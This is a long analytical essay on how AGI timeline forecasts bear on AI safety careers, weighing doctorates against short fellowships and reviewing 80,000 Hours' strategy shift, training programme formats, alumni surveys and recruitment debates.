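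The value of that research is central to Lawsen's argument in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought it badly wrong to treat a doctorate as only a delay. He compared it to a junior research job, though the first year or two of an American programme can look more like school. His examples of useful student research were Alex Turner's thesis and a paper that Collin Burns produced in the second year of a PhD. These show that a doctoral student can do valuable safety research, but Lawsen picked them because they stood out. A student whose supervisor works on something unrelated may do almost no safety research.

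Lawsen mainly argued that personal fit matters more than the median forecast. Supervisors differ in how much guidance and freedom they give, programmes differ in how much teaching they require, and some people find research miserable. One commenter accepted this but thought the forecast should still affect how many people take doctorates, because people should require a better fit before enrolling as timelines shorten. Lawsen doubted that the community should decide centrally what share of its members ought to take doctorates.

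An individual can apply the commenter's point without any central plan, and Lawsen's arithmetic supports it. On his forecast, the degree had to make someone a little over twice as effective to justify the delay. If a shorter forecast left a delayed career with only 15% of its value, the degree would have to make that person nearly seven times as effective. The forecast therefore determines how much someone needs to gain from a doctorate, and fit affects whether they can gain that much.

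Another commenter thought Lawsen had understated the case for urgency. This person agreed that moving a median estimate from 25 years to 20 would change little, but said the probability of AGI within ten years could matter a great deal. They argued that if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, it might be best for 70% of people to plan for short ones, because the community can have more impact in that case. Forethought's work on leverage gives reasons to doubt that short timelines offer more impact, at least for people who can't yet do direct work.

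Lawsen wrote in early 2023, and some forecasts now leave almost no time for a degree. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes to slow development. Someone who applies for a doctorate this December would start in autumn 2027, only months before that date. Jurkovic wants most non-technical people in AI safety to choose work that could produce results within six to twelve months, chiefly campaigning for a slowdown or a pause. A successful campaign would give doctoral students more time.

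### The case against

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who left a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany. The author thinks most academic papers have no effect on the world, often because the problem didn't matter or the right people never read about the solution. Researchers at a company hear which safety problems are urgent and can put their solutions to use. Academics have less computing power and little access to the inner workings of the most advanced models. They may also work for months without learning whether a project was worthwhile, and the isolation and rejection can damage their mental health.

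This account and Gleave's differ most clearly over feedback. The author complains that a student may get just one meeting a week with a supervisor, who might not know the subject well. Gleave's minimum is one meeting every two weeks, but he assumes the supervisor is an expert. The author is comparing the doctorate with a company, where managers and teammates are around all week, while Gleave worries more about people working alone. Both say that the quality of the mentor matters enormously. During his own PhD, Gleave had almost complete control over his time and a supervisor who wanted high-quality research. The author was unhappy and unproductive by the end, and no longer believed the work would have much effect.

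Limited computing power is a smaller obstacle than the post first suggests, and its author called it a "medium-sized deal" when a reader asked. Interpretability, benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) often don't require training a frontier model. Still, the author had regularly given up ideas for lack of computing power. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a common feeling among researchers that they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models, but some company employees say they have little more access than academics. Papers also take a long time to write, which puts off people who increasingly expect AGI soon.

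*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also gives several reasons to do one. Students can try out their own ideas and develop research taste, which is harder when a manager sets the work. Taking a doctoral place may also have more counterfactual impact than joining a safety organisation, because the place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in safety, while the organisation would hire another safety researcher. One commenter added that a doctorate is the easiest source of research funding for anyone who doesn't already have one.

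A more radical objection in AI policy is that the conditions a student trains for may no longer exist when she graduates. Six years of study make sense if she can expect thirty steady years of work afterwards. But if AI systems take over AI research within a few years, most of her impact might come in a few short, unpredictable periods when governments are ready to act. She might then do better to stay flexible and work close to the people who will make the decisions.

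The start of the COVID-19 pandemic offers some support for this view. Some people with no special preparation had a lot of influence because they were well placed and reacted quickly. But others had influence because they had spent years planning for a pandemic, so the example also supports preparing early. Some newcomers have become experts on a narrow policy question within a year, but they are easy to notice, and nobody has counted the people who tried and failed.

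### Credentials and the option to leave

Some employers want the qualification itself. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, points out that running a laboratory as a professor requires a doctorate. It adds that government agencies tend to care more about credentials than small start-ups, because large organisations may be unable to judge technical ability without them. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also says that a doctorate can add credibility in governance work.

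AI companies seem more flexible. Commenters on Gleave's post said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates. They believed that Google DeepMind had required one for research scientists, but not for research engineers, and that it was relaxing the rule. These commenters know the field, but they cited no job advertisements or official hiring rules. A student aiming for a particular agency should check what its vacancies require, since a master's or law degree might be enough.

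Immigration rules are another reason to enrol. A commenter on the applications post noted that higher education is one of the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work in the United States. A foreign student who can't legally take a job in Berkeley may have to choose between a doctorate there and working somewhere else.

The applications post recommends that junior researchers without firm plans apply to doctoral programs, even if they aren't sure they want a doctorate. Fees are about $80 per application, and applying takes a few days to a few weeks in total. Someone who applies in December can wait until the following September to decide, and can leave the program later if a better opportunity comes up or timelines shorten. Lawsen also noted that it is easier to drop out of a doctorate than to drop into one.

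Leaving may be harder than this suggests. The person who quit in Germany had decided before enrolling to reconsider later, and thinks this made it easier to leave. But the same author knows students who should leave and don't, partly because they would feel they were failing or letting people down. The applications post also warns that dropping out can upset a supervisor and harm the wider safety community. The option to leave also doesn't help someone who needs the credential, since leaving after two years would give them research experience but no doctorate. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for a doctorate as a credential more than the case for it as training.

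### Students who left or considered it

*MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* (Landymore, 2025) draws on Forbes interviews to describe the case of Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later dropped out. Blair told Forbes she had worried that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT. Jurkovic, who had been active in Harvard's AI safety club, said that if AI would automate someone's career by 2030, each year at college took a year off that short career. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said AGI was extremely unlikely within five years.

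Other students have written about the decision before making it. In *Arguments for and against me dropping out* (August 2026), an undergraduate in Atlanta describes putting less and less effort into coursework, from about 65% of full engagement to a planned 15%, while organising AI safety activities. Staying enrolled would mean taking about one class, a smaller sacrifice than full-time study, but it would also teach less. The student listed short timelines among the main reasons to leave and immaturity among the main reasons to stay. The student called this belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled" and wanted to think about it more before making a decision, which was due by the end of the year. A commenter recommended switching to an easier subject and keeping the degree as insurance in case AI takes longer to transform the world.

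An undergraduate due to finish in 2028 asked a similar question in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*. The student wanted to help with AI safety but couldn't complete a doctorate before 2031, and was seriously considering dropping out. One reply strongly advised almost anyone who wants a high-impact career not to leave college without an excellent alternative. An earlier post, *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, opens with a narrator leaving Stanford because time seems short. The narrator calls the story familiar and uses it to introduce a discussion of burnout, so it may not be about one real person.

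In total, these accounts describe one named student who left because of AGI, two who were thinking about it and one who may be partly invented. Harvard College's *Leaves of Absence* says that an average of 235 of its students take leave each year, for all sorts of reasons, so a few departures over AGI would not be noticeable in that total. The students in these accounts were also undergraduates, and someone who leaves without a first degree gives up more options than someone who declines a doctorate. Short timelines may have a larger effect on people who never apply for a doctorate, but journalists and registrars would have no record of them.

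People who aren't worried about catastrophe now also advise students to leave university. Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI* reported in November 2026 that Noam Brown had advised promising students to leave university and join AI labs immediately. Brown had hired people who left before their final undergraduate year and thought their work was exceptional. He has a PhD, but explained that he earned it before the current AI boom. His advice wasn't about safety work, and he based it on students OpenAI had chosen to hire, so someone who leaves without an offer can't expect the same result.

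### How people with and without doctorates fared

No study shows whether a doctorate improves a person's career in AI safety. In 2024, MATS surveyed people who had completed its first four programmes, and 46% replied. Of the 72 respondents, 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. That figure combines people with different levels of education, and those who had stayed in the field may have been more likely to reply. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, warns that its sample leans heavily towards engaged and successful alumni.

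Splitting such a survey by degree would not help much, because the groups are small. Of the 63 people in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, only about six (10%) had a PhD. Another 48% were still studying for a degree, so it was too early to know how their careers would go.

In a later group of scholars, from a MATS extension programme, few had the sort of job that critics of the doctorate recommend, though all had done well enough to continue beyond the main fellowship. By December 2024, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 33% were doing independent research, 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had no job yet. If those percentages cover all 36 scholars, about eight were in doctoral programmes and two at safety organisations. Some of the independent researchers may have preferred to work that way.

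A better comparison would follow people who had both a doctoral offer and a job offer, since a university and an employer had each judged them good enough. Those who took the job would probably still expect AGI sooner than those who took the doctorate.

### What the disagreement depends on

The two sides would give many students the same advice. Gleave thinks an engineering job at a leading safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. The author who quit in Germany thinks a doctorate may be the best choice for someone who has tried and failed to get a safety job.

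Gleave and the German author disagree most about what happens to people who turn down a doctorate. Gleave expects them to work alone without a mentor or carry out someone else's plans, while the German author expects them to join a company or nonprofit where they learn from a team every day. Gleave is probably closer to right about the average applicant, because good safety jobs are scarce, but a student who has a good job offer can judge by that offer instead.

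People also disagree about how much useful work a student does before graduating. A student who does a doctorate on a safety problem, with a good supervisor and enough computing power, gives up little even if AGI arrives halfway through. The value of spending five years on an unrelated topic depends almost entirely on AGI arriving later. Prospective students can learn a lot about how much useful work to expect by asking a supervisor's current students what they worked on in their first two years.

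A student's AGI forecast matters most when the timeline is very short or very long. If AGI is likely within two years, a doctorate's training will hardly have time to be useful, and only the research done along the way counts. If AGI is probably more than fifteen years away, there is time for almost any training that works. For timelines in between, a student can learn more by applying for both doctorates and jobs this winter than by refining her forecast, because she would know by spring which of them she could have.

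## Records of what recruiters and training programmes changed

Organisations that offer careers advice, short courses and fellowships have published a good deal about what they changed in 2025 and 2026, but they explain their reasons less often. A student who applies for both doctorates and jobs will probably read some careers advice first, and may take a short course or apply for a fellowship.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

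In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. The charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it had also covered subjects such as factory farming, nuclear war and global health. It now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments hadn't yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people who moved into the field soon might still influence them. The charity also wanted its own staff to work faster, because it expected events to speed up.

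The change affected some teams more than others, depending on how far AI competed with other subjects for staff time. An article on factory farming took time that writers could have spent on one about AI, so they stopped writing new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI. The old ones stayed online but were displayed less prominently. Listing an extra job takes little staff time, so the job board kept vacancies outside AI but raised its standard for them, and it began to feature the jobs that staff thought most valuable. Advisers had already been giving priority to people interested in AI risk. The podcast changed a lot, from about 12 of 38 main-feed episodes dealing with AI in 2024 to an expected share of about 80% over the next two years.

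In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) also reported that it had restarted its headhunting service, which suggests candidates to employers, and launched a video programme. Headhunting suits short timelines better than most careers advice, because headhunters look for people who could do a particular job now.

### Objections and replies

Readers discussed the announcement at length on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many accepted the reasoning about AI but were sad to lose a broad careers service. One person who worked on AI full-time cited a survey in which about 30% of the movement's members said they wouldn't have joined if it hadn't focused on their top cause.

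80,000 Hours' narrower focus on AI could also reduce the number of people who go into AI safety. The manager of the French translation of its career guide had found 80,000 Hours while looking for general advice on doing good, and would have skipped a site about AI. The manager later came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave more to AI than to any other cause the previous year. Staff accepted that they would probably lose some people like this, but hoped to gain others, such as older people who respond to urgency and had not been drawn to the earlier message. The translation manager warned that the narrower focus could cut the number of effective do-gooders, including donors, by 13.5%, not counting anyone the new focus might attract.

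An organiser of a University of Chicago group said it had asked everyone who finished its introductory course to sign up for advice from 80,000 Hours, but now expected to stop. The organisers had already become uncomfortable with how much of that advice concerned AI. 80,000 Hours staff suggested offering students a choice of advisory services, and said the general career guide would stay online. Another reader preferred the new arrangement because students would at least know where the advice was likely to lead.

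Several readers asked why 80,000 Hours didn't set up a separate organisation for AI careers and leave the existing one unchanged. A staff member answered that this would take a lot of time and work, and the change felt urgent. The charity also thought it should tell its existing audience which problem it considered most pressing. It was still considering a second website. The shorter its timelines, the less sense it would make to spend years building a new audience.

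Another reader wanted the charity to commit publicly to returning to broader work if AI disappointed, for example if investment fell below a set amount or models missed a given benchmark by 2030. In its announcement, the charity promised to look for signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it set no such thresholds and warned that it would need fairly strong reasons to change course. When asked about the risk to the charity's reputation, a staff member replied that slow AI progress would probably be bad for its impact but better for the world.

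One commenter objected that the Metaculus question cited in the announcement as evidence for AGI by 2030 could resolve without an AI that can replace most human workers. 80,000 Hours agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said it was included mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. Another commenter said they would have made a decent safety worker but had decided against it, partly because they would find the subject too stressful. They asked how 80,000 Hours dealt with the effect of such material on young readers. Staff had no written policy on this effect, but they gave it as one reason they don't recommend AI safety work to everyone.

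### When the charity's own forecast moved

Until January 2026, the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* on 80,000 Hours' own site referred to AGI by 2030. The charity then changed this to "within the next decade" and explained in a note that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It gave neither period a probability above 50%.

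80,000 Hours kept the same strategy. This is consistent with the reasons it had given, since a good chance of AGI within ten years would still make the next few years important. But it suggests that the strategy never depended much on 2030 in particular. The charity had considered AI the top problem for nine years before the shift, at a time when most of its staff expected AGI later. Shorter timelines probably explain why it narrowed its work so abruptly in 2025 better than they explain its interest in AI.

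By May 2026, forecasts elsewhere had shortened again. In that month's strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) expected AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work by 2040, and potentially much sooner. It chose a conservative date so that the document wouldn't become outdated. It promised to change its strategy if it stopped regarding AI as the most pressing problem, but again named no threshold. "Fostering a fast, innovative, AI-focused internal culture" was now one of its four top cultural values.

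Under the same strategy, the charity typically aims to reach people aged 18 to 45. According to the strategy, younger people are more willing to change careers, while older people can often contribute sooner. Short timelines strengthen the case for recruiting older people, since an experienced security engineer might be useful within months and a first-year student probably wouldn't be. The website is still aimed mostly at the younger part of the age range. The video team and the career services, which include headhunting and one-to-one advice, try to reach the full range.

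### Its advice in 2026

80,000 Hours' career advice is less hurried than its strategy might suggest. In its *Half-year update* for late 2025, the charity said a new edition of its career guide was due in bookshops in late May 2026. The guide still covers how to find a fulfilling career that does good, with two new chapters on AI's effects on the job market and the case for treating AI as the most important problem. Its author, Benjamin Todd, told The Cognitive Revolution that nearly all timelines leave time to prepare. The 2025 announcement had encouraged readers to check whether their plans matched their own forecasts and to consider work that would produce results sooner, but it had also said that not everyone should work on AI. The recording of 80,000 Hours' interview with Todd about the book opens with a question about listeners who want to do good but won't take an AI job.

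The update also reports the charity's survey of 91 organisations about the job board. From their answers, the charity attributed about 181 new placements to the board. Only 45 organisations gave usable answers about the quality of applicants, and among those, about 21% of the best candidates came from the board. The board also sent more weak applicants than in 2024, though the median employer still rated it 8 out of 10.

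These results can't show what the shift to AGI achieved. The placements include fellowships and volunteer posts, and the board still lists jobs outside AI. The charity doesn't explain the rise in weak applications, which could come from a bigger audience, people with the wrong background responding to urgent messages about AI, or software that makes it easy to apply for many jobs.

Its headhunters stopped trying to automate searches fully and returned to slower searches that people run with help from AI. They had decided that a few excellent searches for leading organisations were worth more than many good ones. In the last quarter of 2025, they still produced 647 strong leads, meaning people a hiring manager contacted and hadn't known about before.

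### How long the training lasts

Newcomers can now choose between programmes that take a working week and ones that take half a year. BlueDot Impact, a London nonprofit, runs free online courses for people with jobs or degrees in other subjects. Its *AGI Strategy* course takes 25 hours, which participants can spread over five weeks or complete in five days. Each week of the slower version has two to three hours of reading and a two-hour discussion with about eight people. Participants in the five-day version get the same teaching time but have much less time to read around the subject or change their minds between sessions.

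BlueDot recommends starting with *AGI Strategy*, then taking its 30-hour course in technical safety, and then doing a 30-hour project with weekly advice from an expert. All three take 85 hours, or about two working weeks. That could be enough for an experienced programmer to find out whether the subject suits them, but it is very little time for a beginner to learn how to do research.

SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) and AI Safety Camp both run online for three months. SPAR pairs each participant with a mentor, and most of its projects result in papers, according to its *Research program for AI risks*. The camp assigns people to teams that work on projects chosen in advance. Full-time fellowships involve more hours. According to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, most fellows write a research paper or report of 10 to 20 pages during the nine-week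 placement. The autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS lasted ten weeks and ended on 4 December. One fellow, who wrote *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, spent six months working full-time on the field-building track of the Astra Fellowship, which is run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation.

The table compares the hours involved. It assumes a 40-hour week for full-time programmes.

| Programme | Length | Approximate hours | Main activity |
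|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, *AGI Strategy* | 5 days or 5 weeks | 25 | Reading and discussion |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | 65–260 | Project with a mentor |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, full-time | 360 | Project with a mentor |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks, full-time | 400 | Project with a mentor |
| Astra, field-building track | 6 months, full-time | 1,000 | Field-building with a mentor |

The range for SPAR is wide because the programme asks for 5 to 20 hours a week. At 5 hours a week, a participant works about as many hours in three months as a MATS fellow does in eight days.

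Many fellows also train for longer than the advertised length of their programme. About 70% of Pivotal's recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months, for a total of up to about eight months. MATS offers some fellows extensions of six months or more. A ten-week fellowship is therefore often a trial period for a longer apprenticeship, though even that is short compared with a five-year doctorate.

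MATS opened a ten-week track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, while Astra's field-building track lasted six months. Zurek, who came to Astra from organising effective altruism groups, can't imagine becoming a field-builder from outside AI safety without a similar opportunity, because the job depends on knowing many people and many organisations' strategies. This is only one satisfied participant's opinion, but if MATS and Astra published what their field-building alumni were doing two years later, readers could start to judge whether the extra months help.

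### How many places there are

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, but they will have had very different amounts of training. A forecast of the number of fellows is a poor measure of how much teaching the field provides if it counts someone who spent five hours a week on a project the same as someone who moved to Berkeley for half a year.

Programmes have been adding places. MATS has added an autumn fellowship and now runs three a year. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and called it the largest round any AI safety research fellowship had run. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, even though some accept under 3% of applicants. At least a few of the 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships also left places empty. Funding more places won't help much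 if programmes can't find enough applicants they consider ready, or enough mentors to supervise them.

### What newcomers work on

A fellowship's project list shows which subjects senior researchers want beginners to take up. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, published this month, Garg collected the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labelled each project by theme and treated each one as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

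SPAR's own breakdown of its spring 2026 projects lists about 58 on alignment, evaluations and control, about 45 on policy and governance, and about 21 on security. It also lists 18 on mechanistic interpretability, 11 on biosecurity (a new area), seven on philosophy of AI and six on AI welfare. These figures add up to 166, so SPAR probably listed some projects under more than one heading.

Many evaluation and control projects test existing models, so researchers can get results quickly. Someone who expects AGI in three years has good reason to prefer these projects to philosophy, and the list could reflect that. But the length of a programme also limits which subjects it can teach, whatever the mentors believe about AGI. Even a mentor who expects AGI in 2060 would avoid offering a two-year problem to a part-time beginner who will leave after three months.

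Mentors also choose much of the problem in advance. In one theoretical stream at MATS in summer 2026, the mentor planned to discuss his current research with fellows and settle on a topic by the end of the second week. That is up to a fifth of the main programme, so he could hardly have allowed much longer. Gleave argued for the doctorate on the grounds that people learn to choose problems by proposing ideas and having most of them rejected. A ten-week fellow can practise carrying out a project but has time to choose only one or two problems.

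### What became of alumni

MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded an AI safety organisation. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* quotes these percentages without giving the number of alumni. It also cites Chris Clay's survey of several technical and governance programmes, which found about 80% too, but advises caution with that figure. Clay has said he compiled it quickly and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety.

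MATS chooses its fellows from a large number of applicants and looks for people who already have relevant skills and want to do this work. Many would have entered the field without the programme, so the 80% figure doesn't show that ten weeks of training is enough to start a career. MATS's own 2024 report suggests that the programme made a significant difference to what its alumni did, but a self-report with no comparison group is weak evidence for that.

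Among alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey, 78% were doing alignment research. The share among all alumni could be as low as 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, or as high as 90%, if they were all still doing alignment research. People who have left the field are less likely to reply, so the true share is probably below 78%, though how far below is unknown.

Even a complete count would combine alumni who trained briefly with alumni who trained for much longer. Someone who spent ten weeks at MATS, six more months on an extension and three months at another fellowship has had about a year of preparation. If that person gets a job, MATS can count it as a success, but the job is little evidence of what the first ten weeks would have achieved alone.

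BlueDot's figures are harder to interpret. It has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022 and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute among the places where alumni work, but it's unclear what proportion get such jobs. The September 2025 count of the field gives a rough upper limit, since even if all 1,100 people in it had taken a BlueDot course, they would make up at most 22% of those trained. The real share in AI safety jobs could be somewhat higher, because that count missed many people. However, some of the 5,000 took a biosecurity course, and others were civil servants or engineers who wanted to do their present jobs better, so staying in those jobs isn't a failure.

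*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 fellowship alumni that could improve on these records. It includes over 200 alumni from MATS but only 11 from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so it can support much firmer conclusions about MATS. The post lists as an open question what share of alumni still work in AI safety after one, two or three years. Showing whether the training caused them to stay would also require a comparison group.

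### Which changes came from timelines

80,000 Hours cited its AGI forecast as a reason for changing strategy. The training programmes mostly give other reasons for their changes. MATS added a third yearly fellowship "to expand capacity for AI safety research and talent development". SPAR added biosecurity because it had widened its remit to anything that helps transformative AI go well. BlueDot offers the same number of course hours over either one week or five, which looks more like a convenience for people with jobs than a response to short AGI timelines.

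Some of their recruitment material does convey urgency. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* tells potential founders and field-builders that AI safety "needs to scale fast", but gives no date for AGI. Recruiters in a fast-growing field with many unfilled jobs might say the same whatever their AGI forecast.

Money is a simpler explanation for short fellowships. MATS pays each fellow $5,000 a month and provides $8,000 a month for computing. That comes to about $30,000 per fellow over ten weeks, or $78,000 over six months, before housing, meals and travel. With a fixed budget, a programme that switched to the longer format could take fewer than half as many people. Funders who judge a programme by the number of fellows would prefer the shorter version even if AGI were decades away.

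Some of the changes at 80,000 Hours had nothing to do with timelines. It reduced paid advertising and YouTube sponsorship after an internal study of their impact. Later in 2025 it cut back its efforts to gain newsletter subscribers, and its website traffic fell. The charity attributes the drop mainly to the marketing cuts, so the drop is not good evidence that the focus on AGI drove readers away.

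A funder could give newcomers longer training by paying for more MATS extensions, without settling the argument about when AGI will arrive. Persuading MATS that AGI is fifteen years away might change which projects its mentors propose, but it wouldn't provide the money for another four months of stipends.

### After September 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. That month, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that public attention to AI risk had surged. The attention may have led more people to apply for training, but no programme seems to have published application figures that would show whether it did.

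The timing of application rounds makes a quick answer unlikely. Larkin (2026) noted in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that many winter programmes had closed to applicants by October, and that most recruit only once or twice a year. Applications for the MATS autumn fellowship closed on 7 June, long before the resignation. SPAR's spring 2026 round closed on 14 January, so if it keeps to the same calendar, its next one could give an early indication. Even then, applications would need to rise faster than the field usually grows to suggest that the alarm caused the rise. If the number of places didn't increase, more applications would also mean more rejections.

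Some of the newest programmes are for experienced professionals rather than beginners. In early November, Larkin added an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, a paid fellowship called M3 for senior security professionals, and a course in Washington for technical people who want to move into policy. Recruiting people who already have most of the skills is one way to get useful work done before AGI arrives, if timelines are short, without cutting anyone's education short. The field also lacks senior staff, which is a reason to recruit them whatever the timelines.

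On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit the companies that build the most advanced models. He was addressing people who already worked there, but his argument applies equally to trainees who hope to work there. These companies are among the best-known employers in AI safety and supply many of its mentors. The autumn fellowship at MATS, for example, had mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

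Geoffrey Miller made a related complaint when 80,000 Hours changed direction in 2025. He thought the charity had done harm by encouraging talented young people to join AI companies in the hope of making the companies safer, because the companies had hired them and kept racing. A staff member replied that the charity was less pessimistic than Miller about the prospects for safe AGI, and that working out how to pause or slow development would count as part of its mission. The charity's announcement of the change had named jobs at AI companies as ones where people can do a lot of accidental harm.

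If many trainees took Bengio's advice, they would compete for places at nonprofits, universities and government bodies. Staff who left the companies could mentor some of them, but would compete for the same jobs. Security specialists might find the choice especially hard, because protecting a model from theft means working with its owner. In an analysis Zurek cites, nearly half of the AI companies' vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board listed information-security skills.

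## Surveys of people in the field and interviews with employers

A programme's alumni records seldom show what first drew someone to AI safety, or why an employer chose one applicant over another. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field's recruitment and training, surveyed people about what had shaped their careers, and MATS interviewed employers about whom they wanted to hire. Both organisations were partly studying the results of their own work.

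### Influences on people's careers

Coefficient Giving ran similar surveys in 2020 and 2023, each with a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The funder wanted to know whether its grants had made a difference. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes both surveys and gives results for 2023. Bergal works on the funder's team for capacity-building, its term for field-building. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

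For one question, respondents listed the four most important influences on their career path. They were given no options and could name anything, including a partner. Of the 329 respondents in 2023, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, came next with 11%. In all, 60% listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

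Bergal gives several reasons to doubt that these figures represent the field. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations, and people who come through those organisations are probably more likely than average to credit them. The funder also ran the survey itself, which may have reminded respondents of projects it pays for. Staff sorted the answers into categories by hand and made some subjective choices.

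The survey also missed people who had tried the same groups and gone elsewhere. The 82 respondents who credited a university group might have come from a thousand members or from twenty thousand, so a student organiser can't use the survey to estimate what share of members stayed in the field.

### How long recruitment takes to pay off

The published survey results don't show how soon a new recruit becomes useful, which someone who expects AGI in three years would want to know. They mainly cover influences from 2020 to 2022, so a respondent might have joined a student group anywhere from a few months to three years before answering. Some respondents hadn't started working in the field.

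This delay makes new programmes look weak. Only six respondents named MATS, which was still young in 2023, and it would probably do much better today. A funder who waits for survey evidence will choose among programmes that began several years earlier. If AGI is close, that is a slow way to learn which programmes work.

Bergal also collected career stories from nine people, but warns that they are somewhat cherry-picked. The careers progressed at very different speeds. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, took a master's in machine learning, began a PhD, and started safety research on the side in 2022. He then paused the PhD, joined MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

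Max Nadeau moved much faster. While he was a student, he went to a workshop in California, where someone he met offered him a post teaching on a machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to stay three days but stayed six weeks, and the post led to an internship. He already had practical machine-learning skills from college, so a complete beginner would need longer than three weeks.

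Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, spent a year after his degree on three safety internships. He considers the first more or less useless in terms of impact, and the second not much better. But the year convinced him that he could do this work and had realistic job options, and he then joined Anthropic, though a funder who judged the year by its research output would have considered it a failure.

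Some influences mainly help people enter the field sooner. Catherine Brewer, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety might have sped up her entry by six months. That would be a sixth of a three-year career, so short timelines make such help much more valuable, even for people who would have entered the field anyway.

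### Whether to keep recruiting beginners

One commenter on Bergal's post expected that perhaps half of the people who took up AI safety in the following year would never become as good at research as the best AI systems. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts in 2028, and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment.

Another reader objected that research accounts for very little of the impact people in AI safety have, and that newcomers could use AI models to fill gaps in their knowledge. The first commenter conceded that the argument applies much less to policy and communications, but replied that weak researchers would struggle to find mentors, because mentors gain nothing from working with them. The commenter added that someone with little grounding in AI safety who manages AI agents might soon be replaced by another agent.

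Someone else asked whether timelines should affect the choice between field-building and direct work. The person who replied, apparently Bergal, accepted that short timelines weaken the case for programmes aimed at high-school students. But they said most field-building would still look very good on very short timelines, because people often did useful work within a year of getting involved, including some university students. Another reader had seen high-school students do useful work in under a year.

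Both sides could be right, since many newcomers can become useful within a year even if half never do, and someone who is useful in 2027 may not be in 2029. Neither side had data. The 50% figure was a guess, and the reply was based on people a funder had come across, who probably become useful sooner than average.

The 50% comment also complicates the models of how long to train. In those models, everyone's work stops mattering on the same date, but AI might overtake weaker researchers first. Suppose AI will overtake the student in two years if she starts work now, but in three if she first trains for a year and becomes 50% more productive. She would produce two years' worth of work at her current rate by starting now, and three by training first. If AI overtook her after two years either way, she would produce only 1.5 by training first. Training is worth more when it keeps her ahead of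 AI for longer, so it is worth little if AI improves faster than she can learn.

Other readers discussed people who already have careers. One had met dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Someone replied that two doctors from public health now do exceptional work on AI risk, adding that "We're in an emergency" and that many people, though not everyone, should drop what they are doing. Another reader thought that people avoid starting field-building projects because they fear they couldn't return to an ordinary career. This reader suggested that funders guarantee promising founders a few thousand dollars a month for up to five years if their project fails and they can't find a decent job.

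Recruitment could even bring AGI closer if trainees end up building more powerful AI. One commenter was reassured that only 1.4% of respondents to MATS's 2024 alumni survey worked on AI capabilities, but that is one person out of 72. Someone at MATS replied that, in its longer-term career data, alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. Nobody has measured how much more an extra safety researcher matters than an extra capabilities researcher, but the same person thought the difference was large enough for a programme to do more good than harm at a far worse ratio.

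### What employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about the staff that AI safety organisations needed. It sorted researchers into three types:

- **Iterators** run experiments quickly, learn from the results and use them to design the next ones.
- **Connectors** link theory to experiments and start new lines of research.
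- **Amplifiers** know enough to be useful researchers but contribute most by managing people and projects, or by communicating.

MATS meant these as rough labels, and found that experienced researchers often don't fit neatly into one.

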